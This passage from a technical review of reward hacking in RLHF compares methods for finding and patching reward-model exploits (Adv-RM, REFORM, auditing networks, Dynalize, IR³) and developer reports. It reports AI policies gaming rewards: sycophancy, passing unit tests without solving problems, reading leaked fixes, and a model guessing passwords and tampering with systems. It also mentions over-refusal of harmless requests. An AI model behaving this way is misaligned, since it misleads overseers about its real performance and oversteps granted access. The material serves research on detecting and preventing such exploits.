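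Adv-RM's reward formula makes matters worse by steering the policy away from exploits that work on both reward models. An exploit that adds $b_1$ points to the target score and $b_2$ to the second score changes the adversarial reward by $b_1-\lambda b_2$. With λ at 10, an exploit that adds 2 points to the target score and 0.3 to the second lowers the adversarial reward by 1. The search therefore favors text that the second model scores very low, which may be why it found gibberish and missing punctuation rather than a more probable exploit such as flattery.

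Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will share any bias those comparisons contain. A second model trained on different comparisons should share fewer of these errors, although the people who made both sets may have had the same tastes. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that groups of reward models are more useful when their members differ before reward-model training begins, but that some failures were still common to every member.

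In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on grade-school math problems and asked four language models whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average log probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the four models accepted. In training with a single evaluator, these patterns included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

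In a run with one evaluator, the researchers largely prevented the collapse by giving the evaluator the correct answer to 1 percent of the questions. Most open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is a small number of human judgments. These would be most useful for responses that both reward models score highly, because Adv-RM's filter discards nearly all such responses.

A stronger language model could replace people, but it would make its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a reference judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the models under test. Comparing the models with two reference judges removes this effect if the judges' errors are independent, which is more plausible for a person and a program than for two similar language models.

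### REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang's REFORM method (*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, 2025) doesn't need a second reward model. It requires the original preference data, the reward model's scores and two policies. One policy learns from the preference data, and the other from the same data with the labels reversed. The reversed policy writes the kind of response that annotators rejected, so REFORM labels whatever it writes as the worse response.

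To find overrated responses, REFORM has the reversed policy write one token at a time. At each step it considers the five most probable tokens and picks the token *t* that maximizes

$$r(x,\,y_{<i}t)+\alpha\log \pi^{-}(t\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $\pi^-$ is the reversed policy, and α controls how strongly the search favors fluent text. A similar search with the ordinary policy and low scores finds good responses that the reward model underrates. The search requires no reinforcement learning, since a response of 200 tokens takes only about 1,000 scores from the reward model.

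The researchers did this for the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence training the most. They kept a new response only if it reversed the ranking. An overrated response had to outscore the original chosen response, and an underrated one had to score below the original rejected response. They then retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. They report that the enlarged datasets were exactly 10 percent bigger than the originals, but that would require keeping two new responses for every selected pair, so the number added was probably smaller.

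Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by padding responses or by capitalizing, repeating, or misspelling harmful words. In the 2026 conference version, they report an average gain in robustness of 35 to 45 percent. REFORM also did better on average than RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts, while using about a seventh as much training data. Robustness to capitalization got slightly worse. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other, or about three and nine more errors in 512 pairs. Training on the new pairs alone takes less computation, but it lowered accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing.

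These tests reveal little about exploits. The paper's formula shows that they alter the *better* response in each pair and measure how often the reward model then ranks it below the worse one. A reward model that fails underrates good answers that contain misspellings, but a policy exploits answers that are overrated. Such mistakes could make a policy miss some good answers without training it to write bad ones.

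REFORM's advantage over simpler searches was also greatest for underrated responses. For overrated responses, random changes and prompts based on a list of attributes found failures about as well as REFORM did. REFORM found more failures when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

The labels can also teach the reward model to tolerate broken text. In one published example, a refusal full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences is labeled as better than a mildly harmful answer, although the refusal scores −3.6 and the answer scores 0.7. That label is reasonable for harmlessness. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy kept close to a fluent starting model has no reason to write this way. This argument depends on the KL penalty, and their main reinforcement learning experiment used early stopping, so it did not test the reward model under prolonged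 training. They don't claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust to everything.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues look inside the reward model for signs that a score is undeserved. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other networks. The *Hacker* is a policy rewarded for high scores. The *Auditor* is a small classifier that takes the reward model's last internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when this estimate is low, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses.

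ARA requires access to the reward model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an outside service. It also needs the original preference pairs and a measure of quality for each task to confirm that the chosen responses are good. Those responses serve as the Auditor's genuine examples.

To label exploits without people, the researchers calculate two quantities for each Hacker response. The first, *G*, is the amount by which its score exceeds the chosen response's score, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The second, *C*, is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's internal space, one from the rejected response to the chosen response and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Responses with a high value of

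$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

become examples of exploitation. If the rejected response scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then *G* is 2. With *C* at 0.9, the Hacker's response resembles an exaggerated form of what annotators liked, and *S* is only 0.2. With *C* at 0.1, its score rose for some other reason, and *S* is 1.8.

This rule can also mistake an unusually good answer for an exploit if the answer differs from the chosen response in a direction of its own. And if annotators rewarded flattery, flattering responses will lie in the preferred direction and get a low *S*. ARA avoids relying on a second model, but it can still miss biases that come from the preference data. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures caused by flaws in this data may need other remedies.

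After training, the researchers freeze the Auditor and multiply the reward model's score by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power of 2 or 3. With a power of 2, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its score, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent. The multiplication lowers an exploit's score only if that score is positive, so a team using this method first has to choose a sensible zero point for its scores.

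The table gives the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the unit tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
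| With a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

The most relevant comparison for a team that wants to improve its training pairs is between Adv-RM and a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. Both methods add adversarial responses to the preference data, but the Hacker's responses led to less exploitation on all three measures. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. Even with the Hacker's responses, code gaming was still more than eight times as common as in the starting policy. The full method did much better, partly because the Auditor keeps checking responses during training.

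Only part of ARA's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the Auditor's ability to detect exploits. A KL penalty alone reduced sycophancy from 67.6 to 53.8 percent. An Auditor trained on randomly chosen negative examples lowered it to 49.2 percent, though it was barely better than chance at detecting exploits. The well-trained Auditor lowered it to 36.4 percent. Even the poor Auditor may have helped a little because multiplying scores by a number below 1 weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

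All three behaviors in the table were well known beforehand, so the experiment did not count exploits that nobody had anticipated. The closest test was to train ARA on one behavior and evaluate it on another. When trained on sycophancy, ARA cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as far as the 162 it reached when trained on length. It cut code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent when trained on code. A KL penalty alone did about as well, reaching 47.9 percent on Llama-2-7B, whose starting rates match those in this test. Protection therefore carried over between sycophancy and length, but apparently not from sycophancy to code gaming.

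The Auditor is a learned model, so a policy can search for responses that both it and the reward model misjudge. Beigi and colleagues expect a frozen Auditor to withstand ordinary training because it was trained against a Hacker meant to evade it. They report that it misjudges 4 to 9 percent of responses. These error rates are too low to be consistent with the Auditor's other detection results unless the two were measured on different responses, so the true rate is uncertain.

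## Mining an ordinary training run for new perturbation types

Failed training runs can supply exploits for the first list of perturbations and later reveal ones it left out. The exploits in these runs arose under the team's own prompts and KL penalty, unlike much of what an adversarial policy writes, and the team has already paid for the computation. However, recurring flaws in mostly decent answers are harder to spot than gibberish.

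### From a failed run to a new generator

Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling policy whose replies increasingly began with "Okay". To add this habit to its list of perturbations, a team would let the run continue past the peak of the gold reward, because habits that were rare at the peak become common later. The team can then compare late replies with those of the starting policy.

If nobody measured the gold reward during the run, the team has to find the turning point in the training logs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an AI agent on this task. The researchers planted known biases in a language model judge so they could see when each policy began to exploit them. The agent located that point better than general coding agents, but it does not propose fixes.

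The team then compares high-scoring and low-scoring replies to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer or warmer replies than others, so a comparison across prompts would confuse the model's habits with what each prompt required. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs from the same task that contained neither. One reward, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

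A comparison like this shows that a word tends to appear in high-scoring replies, but the word may not be the cause of the high scores. In Baldo and colleagues' published examples, replies that begin with "Okay" also restate the client's words at length or offer a list of options. Training reinforces every token in a high-scoring reply, so a habit that doesn't raise the score can spread alongside one that does. On the short-story task, the share of the policy's private reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

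The team can test whether the word "Okay" itself raises the score by deleting it from several hundred replies that have it, adding it to several hundred that lack it, and scoring them all again. If the score falls by 0.4 points on average after the deletions and rises by 0.4 after the additions, the reward model is adding about 0.4 points for the word. If neither edit changes the score, the team should look for other features that tend to accompany "Okay". Baldo and colleagues do not report such a test, so the habits on their lists are only suspected exploits.

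A suspicious score can have causes other than exploitation. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes an audit in which a language model sorts suspicious high-reward runs, separating real exploitation from mistakes by the judge, errors in the environment and scoring rules that are too permissive. A team using a preference reward model should similarly check whether the gold reward was wrong.

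Once the team has confirmed the bonus, it writes a generator that adds or removes the opening. The opening is harmless in most replies, so a tie is the better label. Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs, because some should not be ties. For example, if the client has just asked "Can we try that now?", deleting "Okay" may delete the answer.

The retrained reward model can keep part of the bonus. Suppose the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from 1 percent under the starting policy to 60 percent under the trained policy. If the bonus caused all of that increase, it is about 5β by the formula for the optimal policy. Bringing the share down to 5 percent requires a bonus of about 1.65β, a cut of two-thirds. If the measured bonus is 0.4 points, the team would want the retrained model's bonus to be less than about 0.13 points.

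After repeating the edit test on fresh replies, the team trains the policy again from the same starting point. The edit test covers only the habit the team already knows about, and the new run may reveal others.

### Choosing how much a rule covers

The hardest part of this procedure is deciding how broadly to describe the pattern. The table gives three possible rules for the same habit.

| Rule against | What it misses | What it wrongly punishes |
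|---|---|---|
| Replies that begin with "Okay" | "Got it", "Right, so" | "Okay" as a real answer |
| Casual filler before the substance of a reply | Filler that the judge takes for substance | Some natural conversation |
| Any opening that acknowledges the client | Little | "That sounds painful" after a client describes a loss |

A policy can satisfy the narrowest rule by changing one word. The broadest rule would teach a counselor to ignore what people have just said, which is worse than the original habit. Dynalize, the method Baldo and colleagues used to find these habits, produced something close to the middle rule. Dynalize's description covers casual filler phrases and gives "Nice.", "Okay, so" and "Sounds good" as examples. Yet one of the four published replies from the policy trained under this rule begins with "Got it." One reply doesn't establish how often the policy switched to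 another filler, but that would be worth counting.

OpenAI faced the same choice with its creature words. It searched further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" alone would have missed the other creatures, and a filter for all animals would have removed good answers about frogs.

A team can check whether a rule is too broad by applying it to replies that experts have already preferred. If the rule against filler flags 30 percent of the replies that psychologists liked best, it is probably too broad. To check whether a rule is too narrow, someone can reword flagged replies and see whether the rule still flags them.

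The problem with "Okay" is its frequency, so a rule could penalize a reply for the opening only when, say, more than a tenth of the current batch begins the same way. Dynalize cannot do this because its judge receives one reply at a time, so its penalty applies from the first occurrence.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize automates the early part of this procedure and applies the result immediately. It subtracts penalties from the reward model's score while the policy trains, leaving the reward model itself unchanged. Every five training steps, a large language model called the *proposer* reads 32 of the 512 replies in the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives the scores, whether each reply scored above or below the average for its prompt, and the penalties already in force. Its instructions are to look only for flaws in the higher-scoring replies and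 to propose no penalty rather than one that would penalize real quality.

Each proposed penalty needs examples from at least two prompts. Another check by a language model discards proposals that repeat an active penalty, and at most one new penalty takes effect each time. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every reply against the whole list, and the policy trains on

$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y)$$

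where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply triggers penalty *j* and 0 otherwise. The experiments set λ to 0.5, so a reply that triggers three penalties loses 1.5 points. If none of the sampled replies triggers a penalty, Dynalize drops it from the list. The proposer works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

Because the proposer sees a sample of only 32 replies, it can miss rare habits. A habit that occurs at random in 20 percent of replies has a 99 percent chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 prompts. At 5 percent the chance is about 47 percent, and at 1 percent it is about 4 percent. The proposer gets another sample five steps later, so a persistent habit at 5 percent will probably turn up soon. The proposer will mostly miss rare exploits until training has made them more common. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method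 cannot prevent an exploit before it appears in the policy's output. Under Dynalize, "Okay" openings spread as they had without penalties until a penalty that explicitly covered them took effect.

A penalty can also be too small to cancel what an exploit gains. An exploit worth 0.8 points still earns 0.3 after a single deduction of 0.5. Overlapping penalties can deduct too much. Five of the 20 counseling penalties describe unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters. Despite the check for duplicates, a reply that triggered three of these while all three were active would lose 1.5 points for one habit.

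The researchers trained each policy for 200 steps. For counseling, they used a private reward model and the MindEval benchmark, which is scored from 1 to 6. For short stories, they used a public reward model and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, final | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
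| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final scores exaggerate the practical benefit, because a team with a benchmark could have stopped the ordinary run at its best checkpoint. Dynalize's final policy scored 0.11 points higher than that checkpoint in counseling and 1.6 points higher in writing. Dynalize's best checkpoints scored 0.23 and 3.2 points higher, respectively. The paper reports one run for each condition, so it's difficult to say how much of these smaller differences is due to chance.

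About half of the late improvement in counseling came from one of MindEval's five criteria. That criterion measures whether replies are natural and free of repeated phrases and templates, which many of the penalties also target. Over the last quarter of training, Dynalize led by an average of 1.14 points on this criterion and by between 0.19 and 0.35 on the other four. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges also favored Dynalize, by 0.46 and 0.64 points overall.

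The researchers also counted how many of the 20 habits appeared in replies to 1,000 conversations outside the training data. At the end of the ordinary run, more than 90 percent of replies showed at least one habit, and the average reply showed more than four. That average had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around 1.5. The average for Dynalize ended below two, so it seems to have kept most of these habits near their original level.

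Training on longer conversations did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. Baldo and colleagues thought the reward model might then penalize the repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With Dynalize, the benchmark score stayed high.

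Nobody has measured how many exploits the proposer misses. A team could measure this by planting known biases in the reward model, as the study of training logs did with its judge, and counting how many the proposer finds. The count would be most informative if the planted biases varied in subtlety, since a bias that puts "galactic" in every story is easy to find.

### Retraining on the discovered habits

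Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the reward model itself by retraining it on its original 30,000 or so comparisons plus the 15,000 pairs aimed at the 20 counseling habits.

Each pair consisted of two replies that the policy had written to the same prompt, rather than a reply and an edited, corrupted copy. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had a score from the old reward model above the 75th percentile, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. The two could differ in other ways, so a pair meant to discourage stacked questions might also differ in length, tone and advice.

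The old reward model helped choose the preferred replies, which limits how much the new one could learn. If penalized replies had the same spread of scores as the others, the old model would already rank about seven in eight of these pairs correctly. The real share is probably lower, because penalized replies tend to score higher, but the new model may still have learned little from many pairs. Because the old model gave the preferred replies high scores, they may also contain exploits that the 20 descriptions missed. It would have been better to keep the pairs that the old model ranked wrongly and ask psychologists to confirm the preferred reply.

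The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, or about one more correct answer in 770. This suggests that the extra pairs did no general harm. The paper reports no separate test of the 20 habits, so it's unclear whether the pairs corrected them.

Overoptimization returned with the new reward model. Adding Dynalize to training again improved the result, and during this training the proposer wrote the second list, of 15 penalties. Most of these seemed different from the original 20, so Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

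The table compares the descriptions on the two lists. "Repeat" means the first list already described essentially the same habit. The other grades, from a new surface form to a new kind, are defined at the start.

| Habit found with the new reward model | Closest habit on the first list | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked multi-part questions | The same title | Repeat |
| Turning one question into several | Stacked multi-part questions | Repeat |
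| Restating the client's words before a question | Restatement before a question | Repeat |
| Paraphrasing the client before a question | Restatement before a question | Repeat |
| Explaining the clinical evidence | Unrequested mini-lectures | Repeat |
| Interpreting beyond the client's words | Attributing insights to the client | Repeat |
| Multiple-choice answers inside a question | Menus of options | New surface form |
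| Long hypothetical scenarios | Questions wrapped in hypotheticals | New surface form |
| Prescribing a detailed plan | Long lists of instructions | New surface form |
| Interpreting the client before a question | Attributing insights, restatement before a question | New combination |
| Praising the client's insight as "useful" | None | New kind |
| One-word or very short endings | None | New kind |
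| Generic sign-offs | None | New kind |
| Asking about an exercise before the client has tried it | None | New kind |
| Abstract questions about inner experience | None | New kind |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, multiple-choice answers could count as a repeat, because the problem in both descriptions is making the client choose from a menu. The second list also contains duplicates. Its first two entries describe one habit, and the next two describe another. "Talk soon" appears as an example of both very short endings and generic sign-offs. With the duplicates merged, about eight habits have a counterpart on the first list and four do not.

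Even two runs with the same reward model would produce somewhat different lists, because the policy's samples are random, the proposer reads only a few of them, and each penalty changes what the policy does next. The researchers don't report repeating the original run with the old reward model, which they would have needed to do to measure this variation. The run with the new reward model also used what the paper calls a corrected proposal filter, so its proposals may have passed through a slightly different check.

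The closest substitute is the run on longer conversations, which apparently used the old reward model and produced 13 penalties. About eight of them (62 percent) have a counterpart among the original 20, including stacked questions, hedging, menus of options and commentary on the conversation. The share for the new reward model's list is 67 percent, so the old reward model's two lists differ about as much as the lists from before and after retraining. The comparison is rough because longer conversations may have encouraged different habits, but it gives little reason to attribute the new entries to retraining.

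It also casts doubt on whether praise for the client's insight was a new kind. That praise is missing from the original list but appears in several entries from the run on longer conversations, so the old reward model probably rewarded it already and the first run missed it. If so, only three distinct habits might have been new after retraining: curt endings, premature follow-up questions and abstract questions.

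The researchers had already counted the 20 habits in replies from policies trained with and without Dynalize. Counting them in replies from a policy trained on the new reward model alone would have been a more direct test, showing which habits had declined and which had survived.

This experiment is weak evidence about patching in general because it covers one round in one domain, with a private reward model and pairs that the old model helped to choose. It does show that increasing the number of pairs by half, with all the new ones aimed at observed exploits, does not guarantee a safe reward model. A defender of patching could reasonably object that the pairs were poor and that nobody checked whether the patch had worked before running the policy again.

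### Recovering exploited features from the policy

Reading replies works only if the reader notices the pattern. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behavior. The method samples responses from a policy before and after reinforcement learning, then trains a new network to infer a reward that explains the change. It requires neither the original reward model nor its training logs.

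Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

so responses that became much more common must have had high scores. The researchers show the network one response from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and train it to pick out the first. Its scores then serve as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and the true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

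A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, splits each reconstructed score into contributions from many separate features, of which only a few are active in any response. The researchers then take a set of known exploits and look for features that contribute unusually much to them. For feature *i*, they calculate

$$H_i=\frac{\bar{H}_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\bar{H}_i$ is its average contribution on the exploits, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary data. They flag features with a positive average contribution and an $H_i$ above 2. Suppose a feature for padding contributes 0.6 points on the exploits, against a usual mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $H_i$ is 2.5, so they flag it. A feature for helpfulness that contributes 1.5 points, against a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has an $H_i$ of only 0.2.

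For a reward model with a length bias, this procedure flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the text that activated each one, and the descriptions fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. A designer could write a generator for each group instead of a single, less specific rule against long answers. The total contribution of the flagged features also detected exploits, ranking a random exploit above a random ordinary response 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the reward model's own score.

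The method is much less useful for exploits that nobody has noticed. The researchers state that it needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of exploitation, and that collecting them requires some prior knowledge of what exploitation looks like. The method can divide an exploit into parts only after someone has found it.

It could also miss a very common habit, depending on which responses are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a feature contributes a fixed amount whenever it is present, and it is present in every labeled exploit and in a fraction *p* of those responses. Then $H_i=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which exceeds 2 only if *p* is below 20 percent. For a habit in 60 percent of replies, like the "Okay" openings, $H_i$ would be about 0.8. A team using this method should therefore calculate the mean and standard deviation on responses from before the habit spread.

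Beigi and colleagues used the flagged features to correct the policy without retraining the original reward model. In their synthetic experiment, the gap between the policy's proxy score and its true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41 when they penalized those features. In a separate experiment on excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while appropriate refusals rose slightly.

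### What developers report doing

Large developers describe similar work, but mostly on tasks where programs assign the reward. The exploits they find are often bugs in a task's environment, the simulated computer or website where the model works. Engineers can fix or delete a faulty environment, but a preference reward model has no separate part they can remove to stop it rewarding a bad habit.

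Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exploit that people found by reading a training run. Some tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password, and the environments rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or creating its own access keys. Anthropic built a test from environments that had not shown this problem in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials every time, and in about 20 percent of attempts it also tampered with the system.

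A subsequent audit of every computer-use environment flagged about half of them because they either rewarded exploits or left opportunities for them. Anthropic removed these from future training runs until it could improve them. Testers had previously searched new environments for exploits, but they had used older, less capable models and had not rechecked old environments after improving their methods. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of the exploits when given much more computation and suitable tools and prompts. This helps any team that must test a reward before its strongest policy exists.

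Reading a small sample would miss many remaining exploits. On one large group of coding tasks, Anthropic estimated that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes. A random sample of 32 episodes, the number of replies that Dynalize's proposer reads, would include one of these only about 2 percent of the time. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on episodes from every training step. Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes, at 20 percent of episodes or more on tasks that recent models share. A team can therefore learn about likely exploits before they earn much reward. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

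*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi, describes a similar process for coding agents. A common exploit was to look up the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. For example, when asked to repair an old version of the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer version and read its code. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples in which the model recognizes the mistake and continues the task properly. It also deleted leaked solutions from the environments and restricted network access.

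The company then gave a separate "hack agent" examples of known exploits and had it look for more. The agent found many that had not appeared in training, and engineers repeated the search after each round of repairs until the agent found none. During the main training run, an automated grader compared solutions to the same task and set the reward to zero when it confirmed cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, there could still be several hundred in each step. That count excludes any cheating the grader missed.

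Xiaomi also checks for errors in the opposite direction. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and another agent reviews the solutions without relying on the test results. The tests may be too weak if the reviewer rejects a solution that passed, or too strict if it approves one that failed. A team that mines preference data could check its rules in the same way, by asking people to review both the replies that a rule flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

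Fixing the reward may also come too late if the habit has already entered other training data. OpenAI's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality's instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many examples that mentioned goblins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex.

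*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides experimental support for cleaning the data as well as the reward. It first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that included exploits, then tried several remedies during reinforcement learning. Penalizing detected exploits brought their rate below 20 percent while the model's true performance kept improving. Removing the exploits from the examples before any training worked better, keeping the rate near zero throughout. Removal requires reliably recognizing every bad example, which was possible because the task could be checked automatically. For preference data, a team would have to rely on the same rules it had mined from the failed run, and would miss any exploits those rules didn't cover.

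## What repeated rounds of patching have shown

Overoptimization came back after Baldo and colleagues retrained their counseling reward model against the habits they had found. They ran only one round of patching, but other groups have run many more, mostly on game-playing programs, written rules and checking programs. In several of these experiments, old attacks almost always failed against the patched system, but a new attack developed against it still succeeded.

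### Two precedents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person, but researchers trained a weak program to beat it by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing them. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this trap. In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in this attack. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the original attacker gradually stopped winning, but it won again after further training against the new KataGo. Winning took more computation than before, so the paper suggested that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

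Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker it trained on, and its final version beat all the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker against that final version, using less than 5 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search per move, although KataGo is already superhuman with 64. It won only 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096 steps. But the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 42 percent even when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

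Nearly all the reliable attacks used a ring, but its size, its position and the stones inside it varied. If we classify them as we would exploits of a reward model, they were new surface forms of a known exploit, and the network had not learned the underlying pattern from nine rounds of examples. A separate attack on KataGo's official version used no ring and won 91 percent of games, so a new kind of exploit appeared before anyone had fixed the old one. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a larger collection of attacks might still work. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited the number available for training.

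Patching worked better in an experiment where people wrote the attacks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. In each of 20 rounds, workers wrote 550 sentences about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model but not other workers. The researchers retrained the model after every round. For comparison, they trained models on sentences from workers who wrote without interacting with a model.

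For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the more accurate model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial sentences made 26 percent fewer errors, and workers fooled it less often than at the start. Stopping after three rounds, as the earlier *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did, would have made the ordinary sentences look better. After 20 rounds, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was still below that of people, at 84.4 percent compared with 93.2 percent, and its progress had begun to level off. On test sentences from other sources, it did no better than before the 20 rounds.

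### Four rounds with a learned reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for preference reward models. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, serving as the gold reward, chose the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The new comparisons covered whatever the last policy had learned to write, without anyone listing or describing exploits.

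In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting model. For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to a distance of only about 6 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed over the rounds, but gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, which diverged again in every round when the policy moved far enough. This mismatch was only partly visible in the averages.

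Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also quadrupled the amount of data, and more data reduces overoptimization by itself. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, still did much better than the first reward model, so the source of the comparisons seems to matter as well as their number. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have shown how much of the gain came from quantity alone.

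Results were also best when the researchers trained a new policy from the original starting model in every round. When they instead continued training the previous policy, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, so a better reward model does not necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one. Moving the policy's weights partway back toward their earlier values helped on average, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

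Comparisons between two new responses also have a blind spot. A pair can teach the reward model about an exploit only if one response shows it and the other doesn't. If a fraction *p* of the policy's responses show the exploit, the fraction of useful pairs is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 50 percent when *p* is one half, but only 2 percent when *p* is 1 or 99 percent. Once nearly every story contained "galactic", as in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, comparing two late stories would hardly ever have penalized the word. Pairing late responses with early ones would solve this problem, but Wolf and colleagues did not test that.

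Their setup also favored patching in another way. The gold reward that measured success supplied every label, so no label was wrong by that measure. Human labelers would make mistakes, and a bias they shared would survive any number of rounds. Still, every round tested the new reward model by training a policy against it, which is a stronger test than repeating old attacks. By comparison, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* stopped after two rounds because its own attack no longer worked.

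### A hundred rounds with written rules

Liu and colleagues ran the longest series of patching rounds, in experiments on simulated regulations. A policy proposed strategies under a set of rules, and a simulator scored the results. After each round, a language model turned every successful loophole into a written patch, which the researchers added to the rules. A strategy that violated any patch earned no reward. Most of the experiments lasted ten rounds, but they ran five sets of rules for 100 rounds. The table numbers the rounds from zero.

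| Rules | Loopholes found | Round with the highest score | Strategies that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
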